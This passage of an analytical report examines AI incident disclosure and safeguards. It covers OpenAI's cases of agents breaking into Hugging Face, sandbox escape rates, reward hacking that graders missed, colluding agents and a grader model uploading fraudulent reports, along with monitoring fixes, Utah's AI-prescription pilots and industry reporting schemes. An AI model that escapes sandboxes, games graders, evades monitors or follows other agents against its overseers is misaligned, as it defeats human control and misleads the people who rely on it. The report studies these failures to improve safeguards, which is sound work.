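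Incident lists also differ in what they count. METR leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehavior, while the tens of thousands of episodes in Mills's report include results from something close to red-teaming. The Hugging Face break-in can be counted as one incident or as misconduct by 700 agents, and the wiki incident as one case or 17,000 posts. So OpenAI's 19 cases and Mills's tens of thousands don't necessarily contradict each other.

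The formula gives only an average, which can hide the danger of agents influencing one another. A rate of two failures per 1,000 runs could mean that two agents misbehave in every batch of 1,000, or that 99 batches have no failures and 200 agents misbehave together in the hundredth. In the second case, someone who watched ten batches would have about a 90 percent chance of seeing no failures. The agents at Hugging Face behaved more like the second case, because one agent's message board attracted hundreds of others.

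### What a 1.5 percent escape rate means

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, gives a rate instead of a count. Mills reports that the model tried to escape from a sandbox (a sealed test environment) in 1.5 percent of test runs. Anthropic emphasized that the tests were adversarial and that the model could not complete the tasks without escaping.

The figure therefore applies only to runs in which the model faces that kind of temptation. If 1 in 1,000 ordinary runs puts the model in a similar position, and it never tries to escape otherwise, it would make 15 attempts in a million runs. Applying the 1.5 percent rate to all million runs would give 15,000.

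The right share could be much higher than 1 in 1,000 in some settings. OpenAI's models had never solved about 22 percent of the tasks in its hacking test. If Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5 percent of runs on such tasks and in no others, it would make about 3.3 attempts per 1,000 runs across the whole test. This is only an illustration, since escaping would not solve every unsolved task. But it suggests that a developer should know how many of its own tasks are impossible before it dismisses the 1.5 percent as artificial.

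The 1.5 percent rate also does not easily explain the number of episodes under investigation. Mills's sources pointed out that companies do hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a small percentage can produce tens of thousands of incidents. But at 1.5 percent, 20,000 incidents would require about 1.3 million runs, all as adversarial as Anthropic's. The companies may have done more runs than that, other tests may have had higher rates, and many of the episodes may have been milder than an attempted escape.

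A rate is still more useful to competitors than a bare count, if they know the conditions under which it was measured. They could give their own models similar tasks and compare the results. To estimate the danger in daily use, they would also need to know how often their agents face such tasks and how many attempts succeed.

### What OpenAI changed

After the July break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to a journalist quoted by thezvi, and the company kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also isolated its test environments more strictly, restricted internet access and required monitoring for more training runs and tests.

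In September OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* says the pause lasted from September 20 to October 1 and was prompted by a research model gaining limited internet access. So the August changes had either been insufficient or not yet reached every system. Forlini reports that by mid-October OpenAI had blocked models from using the live internet during training and evaluation, and had extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation.

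Competitors can copy these measures, and they can also test most of them without waiting for a disaster:

| Change at OpenAI | Failure it addresses | How another developer could test it |
|---|---|---|
| No live internet access in training or evaluation | Agents reached other organizations' systems | Have a separate team try to get online from inside the test environment |
| Wider monitoring of agents | Monitors were not running on the hacking tests | Stage misbehavior and count how often the monitors catch it |
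| Clearer rules for escalating warnings | What one team saw in May did not lead to a response | Hold unannounced drills and time the response |
| Rewards for stopping or asking when a task is broken | Agents persisted with impossible tasks | Set impossible tasks and see how often agents stop |

For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. In July, by contrast, the tests resumed even though none of the people responsible for restarting them fully understood what the agents had been doing.

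Better monitoring may also reduce the number of failures, because models learn to do whatever earns a reward in training. In an essay quoted by Forlini, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued that OpenAI's training had probably rewarded cheating that the scoring program did not detect. OpenAI's investigation gives this some support. Complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the break-in, and the company says training reinforced it. In the hospital-data case, an automated grader marked some of the model's unauthorized work as correct.

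Suppose a model earns nothing for giving up on an impossible task, gains one point for cheating unnoticed and loses one if the grader catches it. If the grader catches 20 percent of cheating, a model that cheats gains 0.6 points on average, so training encourages it to cheat. If the grader catches 90 percent, it loses 0.8 points on average. In the earlier example, B's low detection rate might therefore be one reason its agents fail so often, as well as the reason outsiders seldom hear about the failures.

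OpenAI's disclosures do not yet show whether its changes have worked. The most recent of the 19 cases happened on October 6, when an AI model that OpenAI uses as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports. That case became public within ten days, while many earlier ones took months. But any October failures that take months to surface would not be on the list yet. For the same reason, the fact that many cases happened in May and June does not prove that misbehavior has since declined. OpenAI may also have searched those months more thoroughly, and its pauses meant fewer later runs in which something could go wrong. On October 6, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive expected more disclosures, though none as severe as those already public.

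### What other developers did

Anthropic was already publishing incidents in its system cards when OpenAI introduced its procedure. According to Mills, Anthropic has also commissioned an outside safety organization to examine its models' behavior. OpenAI similarly let METR investigate, but Anthropic had its own reasons. The Decoder reports that Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents, in which agents escaped from test environments to cheat on their tasks, and that METR had documented dozens more across the major AI companies.

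A competitor would learn most from a developer that published both system cards like Anthropic's and case reports like OpenAI's. System cards can show how often a model misbehaves under stated conditions, but Anthropic publishes them only when it releases a model. OpenAI's reports can describe a case in detail within days of an investigation, though a case report alone does not show how common the behavior is.

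It is unclear how far Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI have adopted OpenAI's other measures, such as training without live internet access or setting deadlines for disclosure. A company can change its internal testing without announcing it, and some may already have had stricter controls than OpenAI. When OpenAI published its procedure, Kai Chen, a research lead on its alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the industry had no common framework with explicit disclosure standards.

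As with safety frameworks, developers may copy the parts that outsiders can check, so disclosure pages could spread faster than better monitoring of internal tests. OpenAI's replay suggests that better monitoring would have mattered more in July than a disclosure page. Without that monitoring, a developer would detect few incidents to disclose.

### New lessons or neglected precautions

People in the industry disagree about how much there was to learn. Some saw the break-in as a new kind of event. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called it the first publicly known case of an autonomous AI system designing and carrying out such an attack. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* quotes Hugging Face's CEO, Clement Delangue, who called it "unprecedented" and asked OpenAI to release the details so others could study them.

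Hundreds of agents divided up the work without anyone telling them to, and some abandoned their own tasks to help the group. Agents that had doubts about an action sometimes went ahead after another agent told them to. The agents also used previously unknown software flaws, so installing the latest security updates would not have been enough. OpenAI believes the unauthorized communication began as a side effect of training agents to cooperate on tasks where cooperation was allowed. Any developer that trains agents to work in teams could have the same problem, and before July it would have had less reason to look for it.

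Many security experts argued instead that basic controls could have prevented many of the incidents, Fried and Sabin report. Researchers who spoke to Mills agreed that simple fixes would have avoided some of what made the break-in look so dangerous. Much of OpenAI's own account supports them. The company had suitable monitors but did not use them on these tests, and one of its teams saw warning signs weeks in advance. Developers also knew that AI systems exploit badly designed rewards. OpenAI's account describes a well-known example from a decade earlier, in which an agent playing a boat-racing game kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race.

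Chen accepted both explanations, telling Fried and Sabin that models had improved faster than OpenAI expected and that the company could have controlled some things better.

The neglect was less simple than it looks in hindsight. Security teams know of far more precautions than they have time to apply, and before July they could not see how much harm any one precaution would prevent. Monitoring internal tests was an old precaution, but the break-in gave them better evidence about its benefit. Limited time and evidence are a weaker excuse for OpenAI than they would be for most companies, because OpenAI already thought monitoring worthwhile for many of its training runs and only had to extend it.

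The two explanations call for different responses from competitors. If neglect was the main cause, they should check at once whether their existing safeguards cover every internal test and whether warnings reach someone with the power to stop a test. If the behavior of large groups of agents was the main cause, they may need methods that nobody has developed yet. Some AI executives told Mills they doubted companies could prevent all such behavior, because companies would have to foresee every way a resourceful model might get around its limits.

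A developer can find out which problem it has by staging a similar incident in a sealed environment with its existing safeguards switched on. If the safeguards stop the agents, the developer mainly needs to use them more widely. OpenAI's replay suggested that this was its problem, although its monitors had the benefit of hindsight. But a model got online again in September, after the company had spent weeks strengthening its controls, so neglect of known precautions is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

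## How companies that deploy AI choose safeguards they cannot check

A hospital, bank or retailer that uses another company's AI model can't investigate it the way OpenAI investigated its agents after the break-in at Hugging Face. The developer knows how it trained the model and can replay an incident with different safeguards, while the deployer has only the product, its documentation and the developer's assurances. The deployer may not notice when the developer updates the model or its instructions, although either update can change how often the model misbehaves.

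Deployers have one advantage because they see the model do real work, often thousands of times a day. Suppose a retailer's customer-service agent handles 2,000 conversations a day and wrongly refuses a refund in 1 of every 200. A vendor offers a filter that should halve these errors. If the retailer uses the filter for a random half of its conversations for 30 days, it can expect 75 errors with the filter and 150 without. A gap that large would almost never arise by chance. The retailer would then know how much harm the filter prevents, whereas a developer guarding against catastrophe may never learn this about its own safeguards.

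The test works only if someone recognizes the errors. If staff read a tenth of the conversations, they would expect to find about 15 errors without the filter and 7 or 8 with it, and chance could plausibly explain that difference. The test is also useful only for common failures. A deployer that wants protection against a major theft of customer data has to choose a product with as little evidence as a developer has.

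### Why buyers settle on the same products

Grigg (2008), in *The Market for Silver Bullets*, tries to explain how companies buy security products when nobody can tell whether they work. If an attack would cost C and has probability p, the expected loss is C × p. A product that reduces the cost by a share S and the probability by a share s is worth

benefit = C × p × (S + s − S × s)

An attack that would cost $1 million and has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year has an expected annual loss of $10,000. A product that halves both the cost and the probability saves $7,500 a year, so it is worth buying at $5,000. A product that reduces each by 10% saves only $1,900.

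The arithmetic is easy, but buyers don't know S or s. Grigg compares them to the owner of a burglar alarm, who can check that it beeps but not that it reduces burglaries. Even hiring a burglar to test the alarm would reveal little about the next burglar. A deployer can likewise check that a filter blocks a familiar jailbreak, but not how the filter will perform against an attacker who has studied it.

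Other economists had assumed that sellers of security products know how good they are, as the seller of a used car knows whether it is a "lemon." Grigg argues that the sellers can't predict attackers either, which puts security in a category of its own:

| | Buyer has the information | Buyer lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Seller has the information | Ordinary efficient markets | "Lemons," such as used cars |
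| Seller lacks it | "Limes," such as insurance, where customers know their own risks | "Silver bullets," such as security |

Since buyers can't compare the products on merit, Grigg expects them to think about blame. A breach damages the victim's reputation as well as its finances, and competitors trying to reassure their own customers will point to whatever protection the victim lacked.

In Grigg's account, an industry arrives at its "best practices" through companies' efforts to avoid blame. Suppose products A, B and C cost $100,000 a year each, and a company that owns only A has a 1 in 20 chance of a breach each year. After a breach, customers who learned that it had gone without B and C would take away $10 million of business. The expected cost of that blame is $500,000 a year, so the company should spend $200,000 on B and C even if they stop no attacks. Once its competitors have done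 the same, none of them can safely drop a product. They also have reason to ridicule any new product, because they would all have to buy it if it caught on.

Unlike companies in an information cascade, Grigg's buyers may all privately doubt a product and still buy it. Better evidence would change their behavior only if it changed what others would blame them for.

Attackers make the problem worse because they can study the safeguards an industry has settled on. In late 2004, American banking regulators began insisting on two-factor security, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Grigg notes that within a year, before the banks had agreed on what to do, someone had spotted an attack that worked from inside the customer's web browser.

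### How well the argument holds up

Grigg offered these ideas as hypotheses for others to test. Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) supports one of them, that buyers are poorly informed, with a study that Microsoft and the security company RSA commissioned from the research firm Forrester. Nearly every company surveyed rated its security controls as equally effective, even though the number and cost of their incidents varied widely. The controls may still have made a difference, since the number of recorded incidents also depends on how many attackers a company attracts and how many attacks it notices. But the companies' ratings would not have helped anyone decide which controls to copy.

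Experience with cash machines suggests that heavy spending is also a poor guide to which company's safeguards a deployer should copy. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, American banks generally had to refund the money or show that the customer was cheating, while British banks could generally insist that their systems were secure. The British banks spent more on security than the American banks and still suffered more fraud, apparently because staff who could dismiss complaints became careless.

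Buyers may not all end up with the same products. A reader of an earlier version of Grigg's essay, posted under the name iang (2006), objected that herding need not produce a single herd. Grigg's model can accommodate several herds, since it allows many different sets of products to become standard. Hospitals and banks, for instance, could settle on different safeguards because they answer to different regulators.

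Hospitals seem to share a preference when they buy AI, though not necessarily for the reason Grigg gives. HIT Consultant reports a study by the company Redesign Health in which 71 percent of health systems had adopted an "Epic-first" purchasing strategy. Epic is a leading supplier of patient-record software. An administrator can easily defend buying from the same company as most other hospitals, but Epic's AI may also work better with the records a hospital already keeps in Epic's software. The figure covers AI products in general, so it is weak evidence of how hospitals choose safeguards.

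Certificates could help deployers that can't judge a product themselves. Grigg draws on the economist Michael Spence, who argued that a degree helps employers identify productive workers only if it is harder for less productive people to earn. By the same logic, if any AI vendor can get a safety certificate by paying $50,000 and filling in forms, careful and careless vendors will both have one. If a careless vendor would first have to spend $1 million fixing its product, the certificate distinguishes between them, provided that the certifier can detect what needs fixing. Employers can also correct their beliefs about a degree once they see graduates work, but a company can't correct its beliefs about a certificate this way if the certified product is never attacked.

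Grigg's argument is weakest where failures are common. Grigg observes that the British bank Barings had a seemingly perfect record until one breach ruined it, while Visa has millions of breaches a year, pays a small percentage to cover them, and is comparatively solid. Frequent losses show which protections work, so Grigg advises organizations not to block attacks so completely that they can no longer observe them. Many uses of AI also produce small, frequent errors, which a deployer can learn from if it counts them.

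### An AI that prescribes acne treatment

In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which its AI writes new prescriptions for acne. Patients answer a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone, and the AI chooses from a short list of creams and other topical treatments. The table shows how doctors check its work, according to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026). The last column applies the rule of three and counts one prescription per patient.

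| Stage | Patients | Review by physicians | Upper bound on the error rate if they find no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, at least 4 weeks | First 100 | Two independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 3% |
| Two, at least 8 weeks | Up to 500 | One reviews every case afterward, at least weekly | 0.6% |
| Three | No stated limit | One reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every escalation or side effect | Depends on the number sampled |

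According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the company can move to the next stage only if physicians agree with the AI in at least 95 percent of cases and the AI has not missed a single "hard stop," a rule that blocks treatment for people such as minors and pregnant patients. The company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to checking every prescription.

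This design is good at catching common problems. An AI that physicians would agree with only 90 percent of the time in the long run has about a 6 percent chance of reaching 95 percent agreement in 100 cases. Physicians also see the AI's choice before any patient receives it, so each error they correct is a failure that the safeguard visibly prevented. A deployer can count these corrections to estimate what it would lose by ending the review.

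Two independent reviewers make it possible to estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose one physician finds four errors, the other finds three, and two of the errors are the same. The second physician caught two of the first one's four, which suggests that the second physician finds about half of all errors. If the three errors that physician found are about half of the total, there are about six. Together the physicians found five, so they probably missed one. The estimate will be too low if both tend to overlook the same cases, as they might when a blurry photograph hides the problem.

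Agreement with physicians is also an imperfect measure of whether the AI is right. Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions in an earlier Utah pilot, has published some early results. TechTarget reports that its AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and sent the rest to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals, and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before approving the others. Agreement rose to 97 percent after a second physician's review, according to ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?*

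The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as they agreed with each other, so some of the disagreements may reflect differences between doctors rather than mistakes by the AI. If acne specialists agreed with each other only 91 percent of the time, an AI as good as they are would fail Nolla's 95 percent test about nine times out of ten.

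### What the pilot can miss

A perfect record on hard stops may be much weaker evidence than the number of patients suggests. If only ten of the first 100 patients should trigger one, the AI has had only ten chances to miss, and a perfect record leaves an upper bound of 26 percent on its miss rate. Utah dealt with a similar problem in the Doctronic pilot. Doctronic could originally move to its second phase after 250 prescriptions in total. If 20 of those were for one group of drugs, a clean record would leave an upper bound of 14 percent on the error rate for that group. The state now requires 250 prescriptions for each group before that group can advance.

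A careful review of every case can still miss a rare harm. If a treatment seriously harms one patient in 2,000, there is a 78 percent chance that it will seriously harm none of 500 patients. If 100,000 people later received the treatment, it would seriously harm about 50 of them.

Reviewing only a sample of prescriptions can also miss errors. If the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month in the third stage and five contain serious errors, a 10 percent sample has a 59 percent chance of missing all five. Over six months, the chance of missing every such error falls to 4 percent, but by then 30 patients have received a bad prescription. Reviewing all reported side effects helps only when patients notice the harm and connect it with the treatment.

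Some harm will appear only after the first two stages, which could be over in 12 weeks. A patient who was not pregnant at the start may become pregnant in the fifth month of treatment. If the AI mistook a skin cancer for acne, the patient might not find out until even later. The chair of Utah's medical licensing board raised a similar concern about Doctronic, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that patients' medical history or situation has often changed after six months. Doctronic's list includes blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

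In April, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. Officials refused because a physician was still approving every refill, according to the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The physician's approval was a good reason to think current patients were safe, but less of a reason to expect the AI to be safe once a physician no longer approved every refill.

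A safeguard's record with honest patients is also weak evidence of how it will handle dishonest ones. After about three months, the state had heard of no serious safety incidents involving Doctronic, but outside testers had found possible weaknesses when they deliberately tried to misuse the system. In its update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state judged that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely, but said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Without that evidence, a low error rate can't show whether patients are better off than with an ordinary appointment or no treatment.

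### What another deployer can copy

Two companies that use AI to renew prescriptions in Utah have similar plans for physician review. Doctronic planned for physicians to check its first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterward, according to *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute. Legion Health starts with a physician's review of 250 requests. The similarity is weak evidence that the design works, because the state asks applicants, in its form *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, to describe any phases, the benchmarks for moving between them, and how they would go back a phase if results got worse.

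Grigg warned that regulators can make common habits compulsory in this way, but also recommended openness as a remedy. Utah publishes its agreements, so other companies can see each test an AI had to pass. They can also copy the limited list of treatments, the hard stops, the independent reviewers and the rule for returning to full review. These features make sense whether or not Nolla's AI works well, because they help reveal a bad system and limit the harm it does.

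Nolla's results are much harder to apply elsewhere. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the company says that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of its AI's recommendations in real cases before the pilot. Another company's AI could do much worse on the same patients, and Nolla's could do worse on a different condition. Utah's permission to run the pilot doesn't certify that the AI is safe, either. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) says that the state does not endorse Nolla's use of AI and forbids the company from implying otherwise in its advertising.

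The agreement also bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical harm caused by the AI's output. If a deployer copied the review stages but left its customers to bear the losses, it would have less reason to act on the reviewers' findings, just as British banks had less reason to act when they could dismiss complaints.

The size of each stage should depend on how much harm an error could do. Nolla's first stage is smaller than Doctronic's, which is easier to justify for acne creams than for blood thinners. By the rule of three, a deployer must review about 3,000 cases and find no serious errors to rule out a serious error rate above 1 in 1,000. A bank whose AI handles disputed card payments might see that many cases in a week, while a small clinic might need years.

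## Pooling experience through reporting, audits and shared standards

A clinic that would need years to review 3,000 AI prescriptions could reach that number much sooner by pooling its results with other clinics. AI developers have a similar reason to pool their experience, since a failure that each company sees once a decade will happen about once a year among ten companies. But pooling helps only if companies report their failures, and someone independent has to judge whether the practices work. Aviation, nuclear power and the chemical industry have tried to pool safety experience, with very different results.

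### Confidential reports in aviation

In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. About six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting program in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licenses. So in 1976 the FAA had NASA, which cannot punish pilots, take over the collection of reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System works like this:

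1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or flight attendant sends NASA an account of something unsafe.
2. Analysts with aviation experience read it, and may phone the reporter for details.
3. They remove anything that could identify the reporter.
4. They alert whoever can fix an urgent hazard, and add many of the reports to a public database.

In return, the FAA does not use the reports to punish people, and it generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. Neither protection covers accidents or crimes.

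The system has collected more than a million confidential reports, which are a good way to discover hazards. Many describe near misses that only the crew would otherwise have known about. But nobody can calculate how common a problem is from voluntary reports, and they are a poor way to measure how well a safeguard works. It is also hard to tell how many accidents the reports have prevented, because other safety measures were introduced too. After the TWA crash, for instance, the FAA required airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground.

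### Peer inspection after Three Mile Island

The nuclear industry also missed a warning. In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water but recovered in time. An engineer at the company that designed the reactor urged it to send new instructions to other plants. The company had not done so by March 1979, when much the same thing happened at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and about half of the reactor core melted.

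The American utilities that ran nuclear plants responded that year by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It collects reports of failures, works out what other plants should change, and sends teams to check whether they have made the changes. The teams include staff from other plants, who can take good ideas back to their own plants. INPO also grades each plant, and the heads of the utilities hear one another's grades in private.

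Devanney, who writes an opinionated blog on nuclear power, attributes the industry's sudden interest in inspection to the Price-Anderson Act. This law requires the owners of all the other reactors to contribute if an accident costs more than a plant's own insurance covers. Each utility therefore had a financial stake in how carefully the others ran their plants. Devanney adds that INPO membership is voluntary in theory, but that it would be almost impossible to insure a plant without it.

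The main evidence that INPO worked comes from Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, which drew on well over one hundred interviews and described INPO as a powerful force in transforming the industry's safety practices. The government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, made INPO's criticism harder to ignore. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that INPO twice gave the regulator its assessment of a plant. The regulator then did its own inspection and, in one case, ordered a shutdown.

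INPO's share of the improvement is hard to tell, because the regulator tightened its rules and plants gained experience during the same period. Inspectors can also miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's thick steel lid, damage that neither INPO nor the regulator had noticed.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care program

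In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14 percent of Americans had a favorable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30 percent a decade earlier, and most people did not distinguish one company from another. The industry's American trade association created the Responsible Care program in 1989 and made all its members join.

The program recommended more than 100 management practices but did not specify the results companies had to achieve. Its code on pollution, for example, called for "ongoing reduction" without setting an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress and sent the results, signed by their chief executives, to the association. The program did not require outside verification. The association, whose approach one of its board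 members described as "velvet glove, but no iron fist," had not expelled any company for falling short.

King and Lenox considered two ways such a program could fail. Poor performers might join to hide their record, which economists call adverse selection. Or companies might adopt the program on paper and avoid the costly work, which is a form of moral hazard. But members might improve even without penalties, because they would learn good practices from each other at the association's many workshops and be embarrassed to fall behind. In 2000, King and Lenox reported that members had reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members.

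However, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that the effect was not statistically significant when King and Lenox used a method that better accounted for differences between the companies that joined and those that didn't. For example, companies that found pollution hard to reduce may have joined to get help.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to solve this problem in a study of 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001. They looked for reasons to join Responsible Care that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. For instance, if local regulators put pressure on a company's plant in New Jersey, the whole company has more reason to join. If it joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too, but the pressure in New Jersey does not directly make the Louisiana plant cleaner. Any improvement in Louisiana is then more likely to be due to the program.

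They found that members did not reduce pollution per employee any more than comparable non-members did. In some versions of the analysis, membership raised toxic air pollution by 7 to 9 percent. The raw trends alone would have led to the opposite conclusion, because the figure for toxic air pollution fell by 11.8 percent a year among members and 2.6 percent among non-members. Together, the two studies are better evidence that Responsible Care failed to help than that it slowed its members' progress.

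Both studies concern the program's original design. The industry later replaced the codes and added a security program with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

### Sanctions, inspection and shared liability

| | Aviation reporting | INPO | Responsible Care before 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of information | Staff who saw or made a mistake | Failure reports and inspections | Companies' assessments of themselves |
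| Inspection | None, though the FAA inspects airlines separately | By experienced staff from other plants | None required |
| Sanctions | The FAA can still punish deliberate violations | Peer pressure, loss of insurance, referral to the regulator | Expulsion, which the association had not used by 2000 |
| Shared liability | No | Yes | No, but a shared reputation |

Three cases are too few to show which of these features mattered most. A shared reputation was apparently not enough on its own, since the chemical industry had one to protect. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) explains that when the whole industry suffers from a failure, each company is tempted to leave the effort to others.

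Shared liability changes this calculation. Suppose there are six AI developers, and a serious accident at any of them would cost $6 billion. If the company responsible pays everything, cutting its own yearly risk from 2 percent to 1 percent saves it $60 million a year, but helping a competitor do the same saves it nothing. If all six split the cost equally, an improvement at any of them saves each company $10 million a year. Every company then has a reason to share what it knows and to object when another is careless.

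But sharing the cost also lowers what a company gains from its own precautions, from $60 million to $10 million. Without inspections, some companies might spend less on safety and let the others pay. The nuclear industry had both inspections and shared liability, and a utility with a ruined reactor would still lose far more than the other utilities. AI developers have no comparable arrangement for sharing the cost of an accident.

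### What AI developers report, and to whom

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing AI developers have to INPO's exchange of failure reports. Its members confidentially share information about weaknesses, attacks and dangerous capabilities. The Forum also publishes accounts of common practice, such as a report on how companies test models for dangerous capabilities, which it describes as a snapshot of a fast-changing field. A newcomer can learn from the report what established developers do. Unlike INPO, though, the Forum does not send inspectors to check whether members have fixed a weakness that another member reported.

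Governments have begun to require reports of serious incidents. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger, developers must tell the authorities within 24 hours. New York's law, due to take effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. The shortest deadline in the European Union's code of practice is two days, for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

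These laws were not designed mainly to help competitors learn. The reports go to officials, and California will publish only anonymous summaries, starting in 2027. Their definitions also leave out many near misses. California's, for example, covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but not in a test designed to provoke it.

The federal government has asked for reports without passing a law. In October 2026 its AI task force told companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behavior by their products. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the order followed an incident in which a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications. The task force warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification," and one of its vice chairs is building a system to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (Stan, 2026,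 *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The system's announced purpose is to inform the government, but if the government passed the warnings on, other developers could check for the same weakness within days.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection. Each company should have controls that monitor its models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor to assess whether they work, and an independent board committee to receive the reports and make sure problems get fixed.

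The accord had no deadlines, but in December the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to some. The table is based on Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timeline for technical safety controls |
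| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee |

The commitments are voluntary, although Trump called the accord morally binding, and the auditors have no deadline. The timeline is the only item on the list that companies have to announce, so competitors will be able to read each company's timeline but may never learn what its auditor found.

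The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because companies must hire auditors a month before they need any minimum standards to audit. The standards are internal, so if each company writes its own, six auditors could each approve a company for meeting a different standard, and nobody could compare the results. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which may eventually fix this.

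### A standards body run by the industry

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a permanent organization, as OpenAI confirmed on September 15 (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by early 2027 (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors.

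The companies' model is FINRA, the industry-run organization that oversees American brokerage firms. FINRA can fine brokers or ban them from the business, and it answers to a government regulator. The AI companies have not said what powers their organization would have, and they plan to start it without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. Without penalties or a regulator, the organization could end up more like Responsible Care than FINRA.

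Li Jia reports in a Chinese-language article for Wallstreetcn that the working group has not decided whether the organization should test models itself or leave that to the Commerce Department's AI center, which some members think has too few resources. Li also reports that Meta and many developers of open-source models would probably not be included at first, but could be later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry worry that the standards will keep competitors out. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that such organizations solve much, because companies and policymakers sometimes create new institutions mainly to show that they are responding to public concern.

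The planned organization could require companies to report incidents in the same way and then publish the results, which none of the existing organizations do. Developers could then compare their safety practices using each other's failures. But the organization may be reluctant to publish results that embarrass its founders.

| Arrangement | Who receives the information | What a competitor can learn |
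|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Specific weaknesses and attacks, if it is a member |
| State and EU reporting rules | Government offices | Little beyond what officials publish |
| White House accord | Each company's board committee | Each company's timeline for technical safety controls |
| Planned standards body | Not yet decided | Potentially, how companies' failures compare |

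OpenAI's voluntary case reports remain more useful to most competitors than any of these, because anyone can read them.

### What an outside auditor can add

An auditor can check whether a company does what it says, which is useful because published commitments and actual behavior often differ. But a company can fully follow a practice that doesn't work, and the auditor has to test the practice to find out whether it does.

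Suppose two developers each report nine incidents in a year. An auditor secretly stages 100 incidents at each company, and the first company's monitors catch 60 while the second's catch 90. If they catch real incidents at the same rates, the first company probably had about 15 real incidents (9 ÷ 0.6) and the second about 10 (9 ÷ 0.9). Outsiders almost never know these detection rates, and without them the two companies would look equally safe. The estimated incident counts will be too low if real incidents are harder to spot than staged ones.

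Tests like this can lead developers to change their practices. In 2026, an outside test found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring, and the company then extended the monitoring to more of its work.

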